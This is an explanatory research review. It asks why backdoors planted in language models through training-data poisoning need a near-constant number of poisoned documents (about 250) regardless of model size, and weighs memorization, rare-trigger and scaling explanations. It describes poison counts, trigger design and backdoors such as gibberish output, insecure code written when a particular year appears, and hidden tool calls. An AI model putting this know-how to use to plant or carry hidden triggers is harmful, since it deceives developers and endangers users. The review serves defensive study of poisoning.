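# Memorization and rare-fact learning as explanations for fixed-count backdoors in language models

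## The finding to be explained: about 250 documents at every model size tested

Data poisoning means planting harmful examples in the text used to train a language model. It can give the model a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a word or a string of characters. Routine testing tends to miss the problem because the model behaves normally without the trigger. Developers collect much of their training text from the public web, where almost anyone can publish, so an attacker needs no access to the developer's systems.

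Previous work assumed that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the training data, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale*. If so, a larger model, which is trained on more text, would require proportionally more poisoned documents. In October 2025 the Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute published experiments that contradicted this assumption. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) implanted a simple backdoor with 250 documents in models of very different sizes, even though the largest was trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest.

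Researchers still disagree about why the extra training data for larger models did not weaken the effect of the poisoned documents. Larger models may memorize rare material faster, which would offset the extra data. The rest of the data may contain nothing that competes with a rare trigger. The outcome may depend on both the poison's share of the data and the model's capacity, with the two effects happening to cancel out in these experiments. Or the model may learn a general rule, for which a certain number of examples is enough at any model size.

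### How a language model learns, and how much it reads

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its parameters are the adjustable numbers that determine what it predicts. During training, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and an optimization algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual next token more probable. Pretraining is the long first stage, on a very large and general body of text. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on new examples or toward a new objective, for instance to turn it into an assistant that follows instructions.

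An exposure is one instance of training on a given sequence, fact or trigger-behavior pair. Each exposure to a poisoned document moves the model's parameters slightly toward the backdoor, and training on the text between exposures moves them to fit that text. Dilution occurs when a model learns less from a fixed number of exposures because they are mixed with more other data.

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, ranging from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, to find the best use of a fixed computing budget. They concluded that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion, so doubling the parameters calls for doubling the tokens. Their demonstration model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter. That ratio became a rule of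 thumb, and researchers call a model "Chinchilla-optimal" when its training follows it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that earlier models such as GPT-3 and Gopher were trained on only one or two tokens per parameter.

The percentage assumption was reassuring because of the Chinchilla rule, under which training data grows with model size. If attackers had to poison a fixed percentage of the data, they would need more poisoned documents for each new generation of larger models.

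### The experiment and its results

Souly and colleagues pretrained models from scratch at four sizes: 600M, 2B, 7B and 13B parameters. The models were dense, meaning that every parameter is used to process every token. The researchers trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents mixed in at random positions. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount of data, for a total of 24 configurations, and ran each configuration with three random seeds, producing 72 models.

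The backdoor was deliberately crude. It was meant to make the model produce gibberish when the trigger appeared. Zhang and colleagues had introduced this behavior in a 2024 study of pretraining poisoning, in which they fixed the poison rate (poisoned data as a share of all training data) at 0.1% and trained models of every size on the same amount of text. Anthropic says it kept the behavior for the newer experiment because it has a clear, measurable objective and because researchers can check for it directly in a pretrained model. Researchers can reliably measure many of the more harmful behaviors, such as writing insecure code, only after further fine-tuning.

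Most backdoor studies report an attack success rate, the share of triggered prompts on which the model shows the implanted behavior. Souly and colleagues instead used perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is per token, because gibberish is a matter of degree. A perplexity of 20 means roughly that each token was as hard to predict as a draw from 20 equally likely ones. The researchers had each model continue 300 clean excerpts that it had not trained on, with and without the trigger, and compared the average perplexity of the continuations. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a success, because the text has noticeably degraded by that point. Without the trigger, perplexity stayed at about 25 to 50 in the smallest model and under about 30 in the two largest.

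The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents and succeeded at every size with 250 or 500. The successes were clear, with perplexity rising by more than 200 by the end of training.

Poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them total 420,000 tokens. That is a very small share of the training data, and the share shrinks as the models grow. The last column below gives the number of poisoned documents that the older 0.1% rate would have required.

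| Model size | Training tokens | 250 documents as a share of all tokens | Documents needed for a 0.1% poison rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600M | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,100 |
| 2B | 40 billion | 0.001% | about 24,000 |
| 7B | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,000 |
| 13B | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |

In the runs with 250 poisoned documents, the 600M model read on average 48 million tokens between one poisoned document and the next, while the 13B model read about a billion. The 13B model still learned the backdoor at a similar stage of training, after a similar number of poisoned documents.

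The phrase "near-constant" in the paper's title is accurate, because the model sizes did not behave identically. In the curves that Anthropic published for 500 documents, the four models are hard to tell apart, and all finish with a rise of about 355 to 460. The curves for 250 documents are more spread out. The 600M model responds last and ends at about 240, while the three larger models reach 400 or more. Souly and colleagues also found that the number of poisoned documents mattered more than their share of the training data in continued pretraining of the open Pythia models and in fine-tuning, both of which need less compute.

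### What three poison counts can settle

The required count, n*, is the smallest number of poisoned documents at which the backdoor reliably works for a given model size and training set. Souly and colleagues tried three counts. At each model size, 100 documents failed and 250 succeeded, so n* lies between the two, and it could be 110 for one model and 240 for another. The commonly cited figure of 250 is an upper bound on n*, because it is the lowest count they tried that worked.

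Even so, the range of 100 to 250 documents is narrow enough to rule out the assumption that a backdoor requires a fixed percentage of the training data. The 13B model has about 21.7 times the parameters of the 600M model and was trained on 21.7 times as much text. If the smallest model needed just over 100 documents, and the number needed (n*) grew in proportion to the training set, the largest would have needed about 2,200. If n* grew with the square root of the training set, the largest would still have needed about 470. Both numbers are well above the 250 that sufficed. The range doesn't rule out a smaller change, because n* could have risen or fallen by a factor of up to 2.5 from the smallest model to the largest.

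Anthropic's curves, which also plot perplexity against the number of poisoned documents read so far, provide some finer evidence. Perplexity begins to climb after about 150 to 250 documents in the 600M model, and after about 100 to 125 in the 7B and 13B models. This suggests that the required count may fall as models get larger, and that for the larger models it may be near the bottom of the bracket. But this is only weak evidence, because each curve summarizes three runs. Also, reading 125 poisoned documents in the first half of a run is not the same training as reading 125 spread over the whole run, and only the latter would let us determine n*.

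The threshold for success also affects the required count. If Souly and colleagues had set it at a perplexity rise of 300 instead of 50, the attack with 250 documents would have counted as a failure on the 600M model and a success on the larger ones. The required count would then have appeared to fall with model size. Comparing counts across studies therefore depends on knowing what each study accepted as a working backdoor.

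### Size and data grow together

In the main comparison a larger model always comes with a larger training set. Two influences on n* therefore change at once, and a simple formula helps to keep them apart:

n* = c × N^(−a) × D^b

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and c is a constant that depends on the behavior and how the model is trained. The exponent a measures how much model size helps the attack. With the data held fixed, doubling N divides the required count by 2^a. The exponent b measures how much clean data dilutes the poison. With the size held fixed, doubling D multiplies the required count by 2^b. The percentage assumption corresponds to a = 0 and b = 1. The formula describes how the count scales and implies no mechanism. Souly and colleagues fitted no such law to their main runs, and the true relation may well not follow a power law.

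Under the Chinchilla rule D = 20N. Substituting this gives

n* = c × 20^b × N^(b−a)

and N drops out whenever a equals b. A constant required count therefore means only that the two exponents are about equal. It gives no information about how large they are. The bracket of 100 to 250 documents, over a 21.7-fold range of sizes, confines the difference b − a to between roughly −0.3 and 0.3. Neither a nor b has any limit of its own from the main comparison.

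Both exponents might be near zero, in which case the model needs one or two hundred exposures whatever its size, and the rest of the training text has no effect on the backdoor. Or both might be well above zero and cancel. A larger model then learns more from each exposure, but a larger training set undoes more of that learning, and the count stays level because the experimenters enlarged the model and the data together. The table shows how n* changes under several pairs of exponents.

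| a | b | From 600M to 13B at 20 tokens per parameter | Ten times the data, same size | Ten times the size, same data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | unchanged | 3.2 times as many | 3.2 times fewer |
| 1 | 1 | unchanged | 10 times as many | 10 times fewer |
| 0 | 1 | 21.7 times as many | 10 times as many | unchanged |

Only the last row conflicts with the main comparison. The first three fit it equally well and disagree about everything else.

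A cancellation of this kind has a precedent in the Chinchilla ratio. The standard formula for a model's prediction error contains one term that shrinks as a power of model size and another that shrinks as a power of the amount of training data. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* shows that the best number of tokens per parameter stays constant across computing budgets only because the two fitted exponents are about equal, at around 0.35. Neither exponent is close to zero, so the ratio is constant even though size and data both affect the error. A constant number therefore doesn't imply that size and data have no effect. The parallel doesn't show that poisoning works the same way, because the exponents describe average error over all text, not the learning of one rare association.

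Estimating two such exponents separately requires runs in which N and D vary independently. The formula in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) has a separate term for each, and one cannot separate the two terms using models that all have the same ratio of D to N. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) tested the coverage of 24 published designs, and 13 failed, three of them because they used a single ratio. The main comparison of Souly and colleagues also uses a single ratio, and only their half-data and double-data runs depart from it.

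The distinction matters in practice because developers no longer keep to 20 tokens per parameter. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (2026) collected the figures for 257 base models. The median dense model below 1 billion parameters trains on about 6,800 tokens per parameter, the median from 1 to 10 billion on 1,040, and the median from 10 to 100 billion on 210. If a developer trains a model of fixed size on ten times the Chinchilla amount of text, the formula multiplies the required count by 10^b, so the count stays the same if b is 0 and slightly more than triples if b is 0.5.

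The constant c can differ greatly between behaviors. In fine-tuning experiments on a 4-billion-parameter model, *SilentCall* (2026) found that success depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data, yet a hidden tool-calling backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750 examples. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a still harder behavior in an AI agent, and 2,500 documents produced it on only 1.4% of prompts. The value of b also need not be positive. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found fine-tuning cases in which adding clean examples turned a failed backdoor into a reliable one.

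### A regularity without an established cause

Souly and colleagues establish that the count stayed nearly level, but not why. Their introduction notes that more clean data could dilute the poison and that larger models can learn from fewer examples. Later they add that size may make poisoning more effective, "provided there is at least a small dampening" from the extra clean data. This condition matters because if clean data dampens the attack, something about size must be compensating for it, whereas without dampening the count can stay level even if size has no effect.

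Theorists were still proposing mechanisms a year later. Seddik and Seddik (2026) analyzed a single artificial neuron that learns to detect a trigger in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, and they describe their result as "consistent with" the large experiments. Several quite different accounts also meet that modest standard.

Part of the difficulty is that "memorize" covers several kinds of learning. A model may store an exact sequence, which researchers call verbatim memorization. They test for it by giving the model the opening of a training text and checking whether it continues the text token by token. A model may instead learn a rare fact, an association between a subject and an answer that occurs only a few times in the training data, such as the birthplace of a minor official. It can then answer a question about that fact even if the question's wording appears in no training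 document. Or it may learn a rule that it can apply to new cases, as a person can form the plural of an unfamiliar noun.

The gibberish backdoor could in principle involve any of these. The model might store the exact random tokens in one poisoned document, link the trigger to gibberish much as it links a name to a birthplace, or learn a rule to continue with random tokens once the trigger appears, whatever the preceding text. Each poisoned document contained different gibberish, and the test prompts came from outside the training text, so a model could succeed without reproducing any document. This counts against stored sequences as the full explanation. It is harder to say whether the link is more like a fact or a rule. Much of the evidence on how memory scales with model size concerns stored sequences, and it applies to backdoors only to the extent that models learn the two in similar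 ways.

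## The view that larger models memorize rare material faster, which offsets dilution

On this view, a larger model learns more from each poisoned document than a smaller one, but its larger training set roughly cancels that gain. Souly and colleagues raise this possibility, noting that larger models are more sample-efficient, meaning that they reach a given level of performance with fewer examples.

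The claim that larger models memorize rare material faster has a great deal of support, much of it from research unrelated to backdoors. The view also depends on this faster memorization offsetting dilution, for which there is less support.

### How quickly models of different sizes memorize a text

Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022), in *Memorization Without Overfitting*, measured memorization during training. They count a context (an incomplete piece of training text) as memorized if the token that the model considers most probable is the one that actually comes next. For a model f and a set of contexts,

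M(f) = (contexts whose next token the model predicts correctly) / (all contexts).

They call this exact memorization. They also define T(N, τ), the smallest number of times a model with N parameters must see each training example before M(f) reaches the share τ. They trained models of six sizes, from 125M to 13B parameters, on repeated passes over about 103 million tokens of Wikipedia text.

The larger models needed fewer passes to memorize 90% of the text, but their advantage depended on the threshold. Models of every size memorized 40% within the first few passes, so the number of passes needed barely varied with size. As the threshold rose toward 95%, that number fell more and more steeply with size. The gibberish backdoor shows a similar pattern, since the number of poisoned documents it requires would appear to fall with model size only under a stricter definition of success.

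Neither earlier overfitting nor differences in learning rate explain why larger models memorize faster. Overfitting means fitting the training text at the expense of unfamiliar text, but Tirumala and colleagues found that larger models generally memorized more before their predictions on held-out text began to worsen. Larger models also reached 90% memorization sooner at a fixed learning rate, the setting that controls how far each update moves the parameters. Masked models, which fill in blanks instead of predicting the next token, were an exception. On the Wikipedia text, small masked models memorized roughly the first 60% faster than large ones, which memorized the rest faster.

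In the same study, the researchers also tested forgetting by inserting a batch of held-out text into training once, resuming ordinary training, and tracking how much of the batch the model could still predict. The share dropped quickly and then leveled off at what they call the forgetting baseline, which was higher in larger models. The view requires this pattern because poisoned documents are far apart in training, and a model must retain something from one to the next. But M(f) also measures prediction accuracy, and larger models predict more tokens correctly even in text they have never read, so part of the higher baseline may reflect better general prediction.

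A further test, in the 125M model, is less favorable to this view. Several exposures in a row raised the baseline by about a hundredth, while exposures spread through training raised it by only about a thousandth, whatever the spacing. Poisoned documents scattered at random resemble the spread-out case. If larger models behaved the same way, it would be hard to explain how 250 scattered documents could together create a backdoor.

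### Unique identifiers and triggers

One experiment in the study comes closer to the structure of a backdoor. Tirumala and colleagues put a unique identifier, built from a new token that occurred nowhere else, in front of every training example, and the 125M model memorized the text faster. Adding the new tokens to the vocabulary without using them also helped, since it enlarged the model slightly, but using them as identifiers helped more. They also found that models memorize nouns and numbers sooner than other parts of speech, and suggest that such words act as natural identifiers.

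A trigger resembles an identifier because it is a distinctive string that almost never appears in clean text. In each poisoned document, the model can connect the trigger to what follows, and ordinary text rarely contradicts that connection. This could explain why a model learns a backdoor from a few hundred documents but fails to learn many facts that appear in just as many.

The comparison is limited because each identifier came before one fixed passage, which the model reread on every pass, while the trigger comes before different gibberish in every poisoned document. The researchers also tested only one model size, so their result shows that a distinctive cue speeds up memorization but not that larger models benefit more from one. The trigger's rarity could therefore explain a low count at every size even if larger models don't memorize faster.

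### Extraction and factual recall

Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, used a stricter test on models that had finished training. They call a string extractable with k tokens of context if the model reproduces it exactly when prompted with the k tokens that precede it in the training data. They tested for exact 50-token continuations in four GPT-Neo models, from 125M to 6B parameters, all trained on the Pile, an 825-gigabyte dataset.

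A tenfold increase in model size raised the extractable share of the sampled passages by 19 percentage points. GPT-2 models, which had trained on different text, received the same prompts as a check that the larger models were not simply better at guessing. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size. Extraction also rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of times a passage occurred in the training data.

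These two trends can give an estimate of a, the exponent for model size in the formula for the required count. Suppose the effects add, so that the extractable share rises by p points for each tenfold increase in size and by q points for each tenfold increase in repetition. A model ten times as large then reaches the same share with 10^(p/q) times fewer repetitions, so a = p/q. With p at 19, a would be 1 if tenfold repetition also added 19 points, and 0.5 if it added 38. Either value is large enough to matter over a 21.7-fold range of model sizes.

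The number of repetitions needed for memorization varies much more across models and datasets than the trend with size does. Of the passages that occurred 100 times, the 2.7B GPT-Neo model reproduced 53.6%, while a 3B T5 model, trained to fill in blanks in a different dataset, correctly filled in only 3.5%. Larger OPT models, trained on a deduplicated dataset that overlaps with the Pile, also memorized more than smaller ones, but even the 66B version memorized less of the Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo. Carlini and colleagues could not tell whether careful data preparation or the slightly different data caused this gap.

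Facts are a closer match to backdoors than exact passages are, because the same fact can appear in many wordings. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a trivia question and its answer. The accuracy of the 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM rose from 25% on questions with about 10 such documents to more than 55% on those with about 10,000. To test whether the documents caused the difference, they removed all such documents for a sample of questions and retrained a 4.8-billion-parameter model. Its accuracy fell sharply on the questions that originally had many documents. The counts overstate the number of useful exposures, since only a third of the matched documents they checked by hand contained enough information to answer the question.

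Accuracy on rare facts also improved with model size, but slowly. On questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, BLOOM's accuracy rose linearly with the logarithm of model size. Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated this trend and estimated that a model would need more than 10^18 parameters to match people who had the background text in front of them. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026), which tested 31 models on six kinds of fact, also found that accuracy increased with size. It rose from 13% in the 160M Pythia model to 53% in the 12B one, and from 28% to 64% between the 0.6B and 14B models of the Qwen3 family.

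### Why a larger model might gain more from each exposure

A larger model can store more, but this does not explain why it would retain more from a single update. Two studies from 2026 propose mechanisms for this effect.

In *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026) trained small models on 100,000 random 100-bit sequences instead of text, with some sequences appearing far more often than others. Random bits have no grammar or meaning, so a model can predict them only by memorizing them. Larger models still needed fewer presentations. The models tended to master the rarer sequences later in training, but after fewer presentations than the common ones, which suggests that the models became better at memorizing with practice. To test this, the researchers replaced all the sequences with new random ones partway through training. Accuracy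 fell to chance and then recovered much faster than it had first risen, and the largest single-layer model learned some new sequences from one presentation.

Nguyen and colleagues found that the speed of memorization grew as a power of training time, an effect they call meta-memorization. The exponent was nearly the same at every model size, but larger models kept accelerating for longer. If the same holds for poisoning, the 13B model would have two advantages, since it is larger and trains on more text.

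One of the smaller experiments by Souly and colleagues allows a rough check. They took a 6.9B Pythia model from three points in its pretraining (about a quarter of the way through, halfway, and almost at the end) and trained each version at the same learning rate on batches made up entirely of poisoned text. In all three cases, a backdoor that switches the output from English to German worked well after four batches. The extra pretraining brought no visible gain, but each batch held about a thousand sequences, so the test would have missed a difference of a few hundred exposures.

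Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, explain the advantage through retention. Their simplified model learns a mixture of common and rare tasks with a limited number of shared features. Training on the common tasks changes those features, and this can erase what the model learned from the last rare example. The researchers prove that the size of this disturbance is at most

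2 × √(λ × δ),

where λ is the strength of the strongest feature in the common tasks and δ is the part of those tasks that the model has not yet captured. A wide model can capture nearly all of the common tasks. Then δ is close to zero, the common examples barely change the features, and the rare learning survives.

In one test, models went 1,280 training steps at a time without seeing a rare task. Narrow models learned some of the task at each appearance and lost it before the next, while wide models kept more of it and built on it. The researchers also inserted new tasks into the pretraining of OLMo language models with 4M to 4B parameters. Only the larger models learned the tasks that were both rare and complex, and these models also showed less interference between tasks.

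This is the best available account of how size could offset dilution, because it concerns what happens between exposures. It might also explain why spread-out exposures had so little effect on the 125M model of Tirumala and colleagues. But it does not obviously apply to the gibberish backdoor, which is a simple behavior. The 600M model in the main poisoning experiment learned that backdoor despite the long gaps between poisoned documents, so the model was evidently large enough to retain it.

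Learning rates complicate comparisons between model sizes. *TRAP* (2026) trained Pythia models of 70M to 1B parameters on small datasets and found that, with training settings held fixed, size mostly changed how fast the models memorized. When the 1B model trained at a tenth of the 70M model's learning rate, it appeared to memorize less. Learning rate also affects backdoors. When Souly and colleagues lowered it sixteenfold in fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90. Developers usually train larger models at lower learning rates, which could hide part of the advantage of size.

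### Poisoning experiments that vary only model size

Fine-tuning experiments can test the claim about size directly on harmful behavior, because researchers can give every model the same data. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, fine-tuned 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each dataset had 5,000 examples, of which 0%, 0.5%, 1%, 1.5% or 2% (at most 100) were poisoned. Training ran for five epochs.

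The researchers used three kinds of poison, which taught models to answer harmful requests, to show a political bias, or to write insecure code when the prompt gave a particular year (a backdoor). They scored each behavior from 0 to 1, subtracted the model's score before fine-tuning, and estimated how the increase depended on the logarithm of model size, adjusting for poison rate and model family. The last column below converts their estimates to a tenfold increase in model size, assuming the logarithm is natural.

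| Poisoned behavior | Estimated effect after five passes | p-value | Extra score for a model ten times as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering harmful requests | 0.063 | 0.001 | about 0.15 |
| Political bias | 0.040 | 0.022 | about 0.09 |
| Backdoor in code | 0.024 | 0.129 | about 0.06 |

Larger models learned more of the harmful behavior from the same examples. The evidence is weakest for the backdoor, the most important case here, because an effect of that size could plausibly arise by chance. In one family, Gemma-2, larger versions were instead less susceptible. Without that family, the backdoor effect after five passes also becomes statistically significant. In the extended version of the paper, Bowen and colleagues suggest that Gemma-2 may differ because of distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs), or because its smallest version is unusually vulnerable.

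They also suggest that the overall trend may arise because larger models are more sample-efficient, or because fine-tuning removes their safety training more easily. The second explanation does not involve memorizing rare material, and it would not apply to a gibberish backdoor planted in pretraining, before any safety training. An exploratory analysis found no sign that the size effect depended on the poison rate, but the lowest nonzero rate tested was 0.5%, about 70 times the highest rate in the 250-document pretraining runs.

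In an earlier experiment with a fixed poison count, *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) fine-tuned models of 770M to 11B parameters with 100 poisoned examples that taught them to misjudge the sentiment of a text. The 3B model made the intended error more than twice as often as the 770M model, and larger models needed fewer training steps to reach the same error rate. But Bowen and colleagues point out that a second attack in the same study, designed to degrade the model's output in general, affected the two smaller models about equally and the 11B model less.

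### Faster memorization alone predicts a falling count

If this evidence carries over to backdoors, it shows that a is above zero, but it does not explain a constant count. If larger models learn more from each exposure and clean data does no damage (b = 0), the required count should fall as models grow. The table shows how far it would fall, starting from the highest count that the experiments allow for the 600M model. The last column gives the values of b that would keep the count within the observed range of 100 to 250 documents.

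| Size exponent a | Count at 600M | Count at 13B if b = 0 | Values of b that fit the observed range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 250 | 184 | −0.2 to 0.4 |
| 0.25 | 250 | 116 | −0.05 to 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 250 | 54 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| 1 | 250 | 12 | 0.7 to 1.3 |

The attack on the 13B model failed with 100 documents, so without dilution *a* can be at most about 0.3. Only a weak size effect could exist without substantial dilution to offset it, and the earlier response of the larger models in Anthropic's curves may be a sign of one.

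Other kinds of learning offer some evidence of both effects. *Mitigating Memorization In Language Models* (2024) found that, in small test models, more training data reduced memorization and more layers increased it. But the two effects must also be of similar strength for the view to hold, and nothing in the proposed mechanisms requires this. Meta-memorization has no term for dilution, and the retention account of Huang and colleagues gives no reason why larger models should reduce interference at the same rate that extra data increases it. Without such a reason, the fixed count is a coincidence of the 20-to-1 ratio of tokens to parameters.

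Fine-tuning results make the coincidence harder to accept. Souly and colleagues fitted formulas to runs in which the dataset grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. By those formulas, the hundredfold increase raises the number of poisoned examples required by only about three for Llama-3.1-8B and about five for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Other formulas might fit equally well, but dilution clearly had little effect in these runs. If larger models also learn faster in fine-tuning, as Bowen and colleagues found for two of three behaviors, the number required in fine-tuning should fall as models get larger.

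Pretraining from scratch could differ, since a model's parameters change much more during it. The Hubble paper compares memorization of passages across different amounts of training text, at 1B and 8B parameters.

### Memorizing tokens and learning a triggered behavior

By the measure M(f), a backdoor is also a different kind of thing from a memorized text, although the argument from memorization depends on their being the same. A model with a perfect gibberish backdoor would score almost zero on the gibberish in a new poisoned document, because random tokens are unpredictable. A model could also memorize all 250 poisoned documents word for word and still write normally when the trigger follows an unfamiliar passage.

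Backdoors also differ from memorized passages in the cues they need. Carlini and colleagues could extract 33% of their passages from the 6B model with 50 tokens of context, and 65% with 450 tokens. Much verbatim memory therefore comes out only after a long, exact prompt, whereas a trigger is short and must work after any text. Factual recall is a better comparison in this respect, but it requires the model to pick one correct answer from many plausible ones, while almost any string of random tokens counts as gibberish. This may make the backdoor easier to learn and reduce the advantage of a larger model.

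There is also direct evidence that model size can affect memorization and generalization differently. *Latent Taxonomies* (2026) continued the pretraining of Pythia models of several sizes and measured how readily they extended newly learned properties to related categories, as a person might extend a fact about robins to other birds. Larger models memorized the training material faster but were slower to generalize over the first 1,000 steps. This result may not carry over to backdoors, because applying a trigger to new text is a much simpler generalization than reasoning about categories. If it carries over even partly, size helps the attack less than the memorization studies imply, and a small amount of dilution would be enough to keep the number of poisoned examples needed constant across model sizes.

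## The view that a rare trigger meets little competition, so only exposures count

If a trigger appears only in the poisoned documents, the model never sees it followed by normal writing, so training on clean text does little to change the model's response to it. On this view, learning the backdoor depends on the number of exposures, and neither the model's size nor the amount of other text matters much. In the formula for the required count, a and b are both close to zero.

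This view is appealing because it doesn't need large effects to cancel by coincidence. But models forget, so the view holds only if a model loses almost nothing of what it learned about the trigger during the long gaps between poisoned documents.

### How a weight matrix can hold a rare pair undisturbed

Theorists study this kind of learning with an associative memory, a simplified model of a single weight matrix inside a language model. Each input x, such as a word, has a vector e_x of d numbers (its embedding), and each possible output y has a vector u_y. The matrix W gives every pair a score,

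score(x, y) = u_yᵀ W e_x,

and the memory answers with the highest-scoring output. To store a pair, training adds the outer product u_y e_xᵀ to W. This is a d-by-d grid in which each entry multiplies one number from u_y by one number from e_x. If all the vectors have length 1, the addition raises the score of the stored pair by 1. It changes the score of any other pair (x′, y′) by

(u_y′ · u_y) × (e_x′ · e_x),

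which is the overlap between the two outputs times the overlap between the two inputs.

Random vectors in a space of d dimensions are nearly perpendicular when d is large, with a typical overlap of about 1/√d. Storing one pair therefore shifts the score of an unrelated pair by only about 1/d. The 6.9B Pythia model has a width of 4,096, so the shift is about 0.00024. Shifts are as likely to be upward as downward, so they partly cancel, and N other pairs together disturb a score by about √N/d. That disturbance reaches 1, the strength of a single exposure, only when N approaches d², or about 17 million pairs.

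Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, proved a precise version of this argument. With random embeddings, a d-by-d matrix can store a number of pairs roughly proportional to its d² parameters, even though at most d vectors can be exactly perpendicular to one another. A single step of gradient descent, the basic method of adjusting parameters to reduce error, can build such a matrix. They also trained such matrices and found that the number of pairs each could recall with at least 99% accuracy grew with the parameter count as predicted.

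A backdoor would be one more pair in such a memory. Each poisoned document strengthens the link from the trigger to gibberish, while clean text strengthens millions of other links and barely changes this one. The same reasoning could explain why unique identifiers sped up memorization.

Cabannes, Dohmatob and Bietti (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Associative Memories*, worked out how the error of these memories depends on data and size. As *A Tale of Tails* (2024) restates their result, when a few inputs are common and most are rare, the error after T training examples is roughly

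T^(−(1 − 1/β)) + d^(−c),

where β describes how steeply input frequencies fall off and c depends on how the memory weights its pairs. The first term comes from inputs too rare to have appeared in the data, and the second from interference in a matrix of limited size. Extra data shrinks the first term and leaves the second alone, so on average more text never makes this memory worse.

In real models, the input to a weight matrix is often a sum of several embeddings, as *Birth of a Transformer* (2023) points out. After the trigger, the model's internal state also carries information about the preceding text, and clean documents constantly train the model's response to that information. Cabannes, Şimşek and Bietti (2024), in *Learning Associative Memories with Gradient Descent*, found that correlated embeddings and unequal token frequencies cause associations to interfere with one another, so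 that learning oscillates before it settles. The theory makes low interference plausible, but how low it is in a language model has to be measured by experiment.

### Why rarity need not slow learning

Isolation protects what the model has learned, but the model must also learn the pair in the first place. Plain gradient descent is slow at this because it averages over all the data. Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, illustrate the problem with a toy example in which each class of output has its own parameter. If a class makes up a share π of the data and the step size is α, the fraction of its error that remains after t steps is

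(1 − απ)^t.

A class that is a thousand times rarer takes about a thousand times as many steps to learn. If language models learned this way, the poison's share of the data would matter a lot, much as the percentage assumption implies.

Most language models are instead trained with Adam, an optimizer that divides each parameter's gradient (the direction and size of the proposed adjustment) by a running estimate of the gradient's usual size. This cancels π in the toy example, so a rare class takes steps as large as a common one. When Kunstner and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model on Wikipedia text, gradient descent made little or no progress on the rarest words, whereas Adam made progress on words of every frequency.

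One of their image experiments is closer to a backdoor. They added about 10,000 new classes to the ten in a handwritten-digit dataset. Each new class had five images with a distinctive barcode in one corner. The barcode is rather like a trigger, since it is a small mark that determines the correct answer. Adam learned both the original and the new classes, but gradient descent learned almost nothing about the new ones.

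The result applies only partly to backdoors, because Kunstner and colleagues studied rare outputs and a trigger is a rare input. Their toy example also gives each class its own parameter, while a language model uses most of its parameters for both clean and poisoned text. For those shared parameters, Adam's estimate of the usual gradient size comes almost entirely from clean text, so dividing by that estimate does not produce larger steps for poisoned text in particular.

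### Counting exposures in the Pythia experiments

The smaller experiments by Souly and colleagues on the 6.9B Pythia model test the view more directly because they hold model size fixed. In one set of runs, the researchers continued pretraining for 300 steps while poisoning between 0.1% and 5% of the data with the English-to-German backdoor. At the lowest rate, the model trained on about fifty times as much text per poisoned sample as at the highest. Attack success still depended on how many poisoned samples the model had trained on, and the formula the researchers fitted to these runs has no term for dataset size.

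This is good evidence that b is small over short distances. A Pythia batch, the group of sequences used for one update, holds 1,024 sequences of about 2,000 tokens. At a poison rate of 0.1%, a poisoned sequence therefore appeared on average once every two million tokens. In the main experiment, the average gap between poisoned sequences was 24 times as long for the 600M model and about 500 times as long for the 13B model.

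Another set of runs varied the share of poisoned sequences in each poisoned batch (10%, 25% or 50%) and how often such a batch appeared (every step, every second step or every fifth step). Inserting clean batches between poisoned ones did not change the number of poisoned sequences the model needed to learn the backdoor, but the model needed more of them when they made up a larger share of each poisoned batch.

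Souly and colleagues tentatively suggest that the model must take a certain number of sequential gradient steps on poisoned data. All the sequences in a batch contribute to a single update, so 500 poisoned sequences move the parameters once if they share a batch, but 500 times if they are spread over 500 batches, with each update building on the earlier ones. Adam strengthens the effect because it largely removes the difference between large and small gradients. But the number of steps cannot be all that matters either, because batches with more poisoned sequences reached a given success rate in slightly fewer steps.

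The main experiment cannot show whether the backdoor depends on the number of poisoned documents or the number of training steps that include them. If its batches were the size of Pythia's, the 600M model trained on about 5,700 of them, and two of 250 randomly placed documents would share a batch only about five times. In the 13B run this would almost never happen. Both models would therefore have taken close to 250 poisoned steps, so the fixed count could equally be a count of updates.

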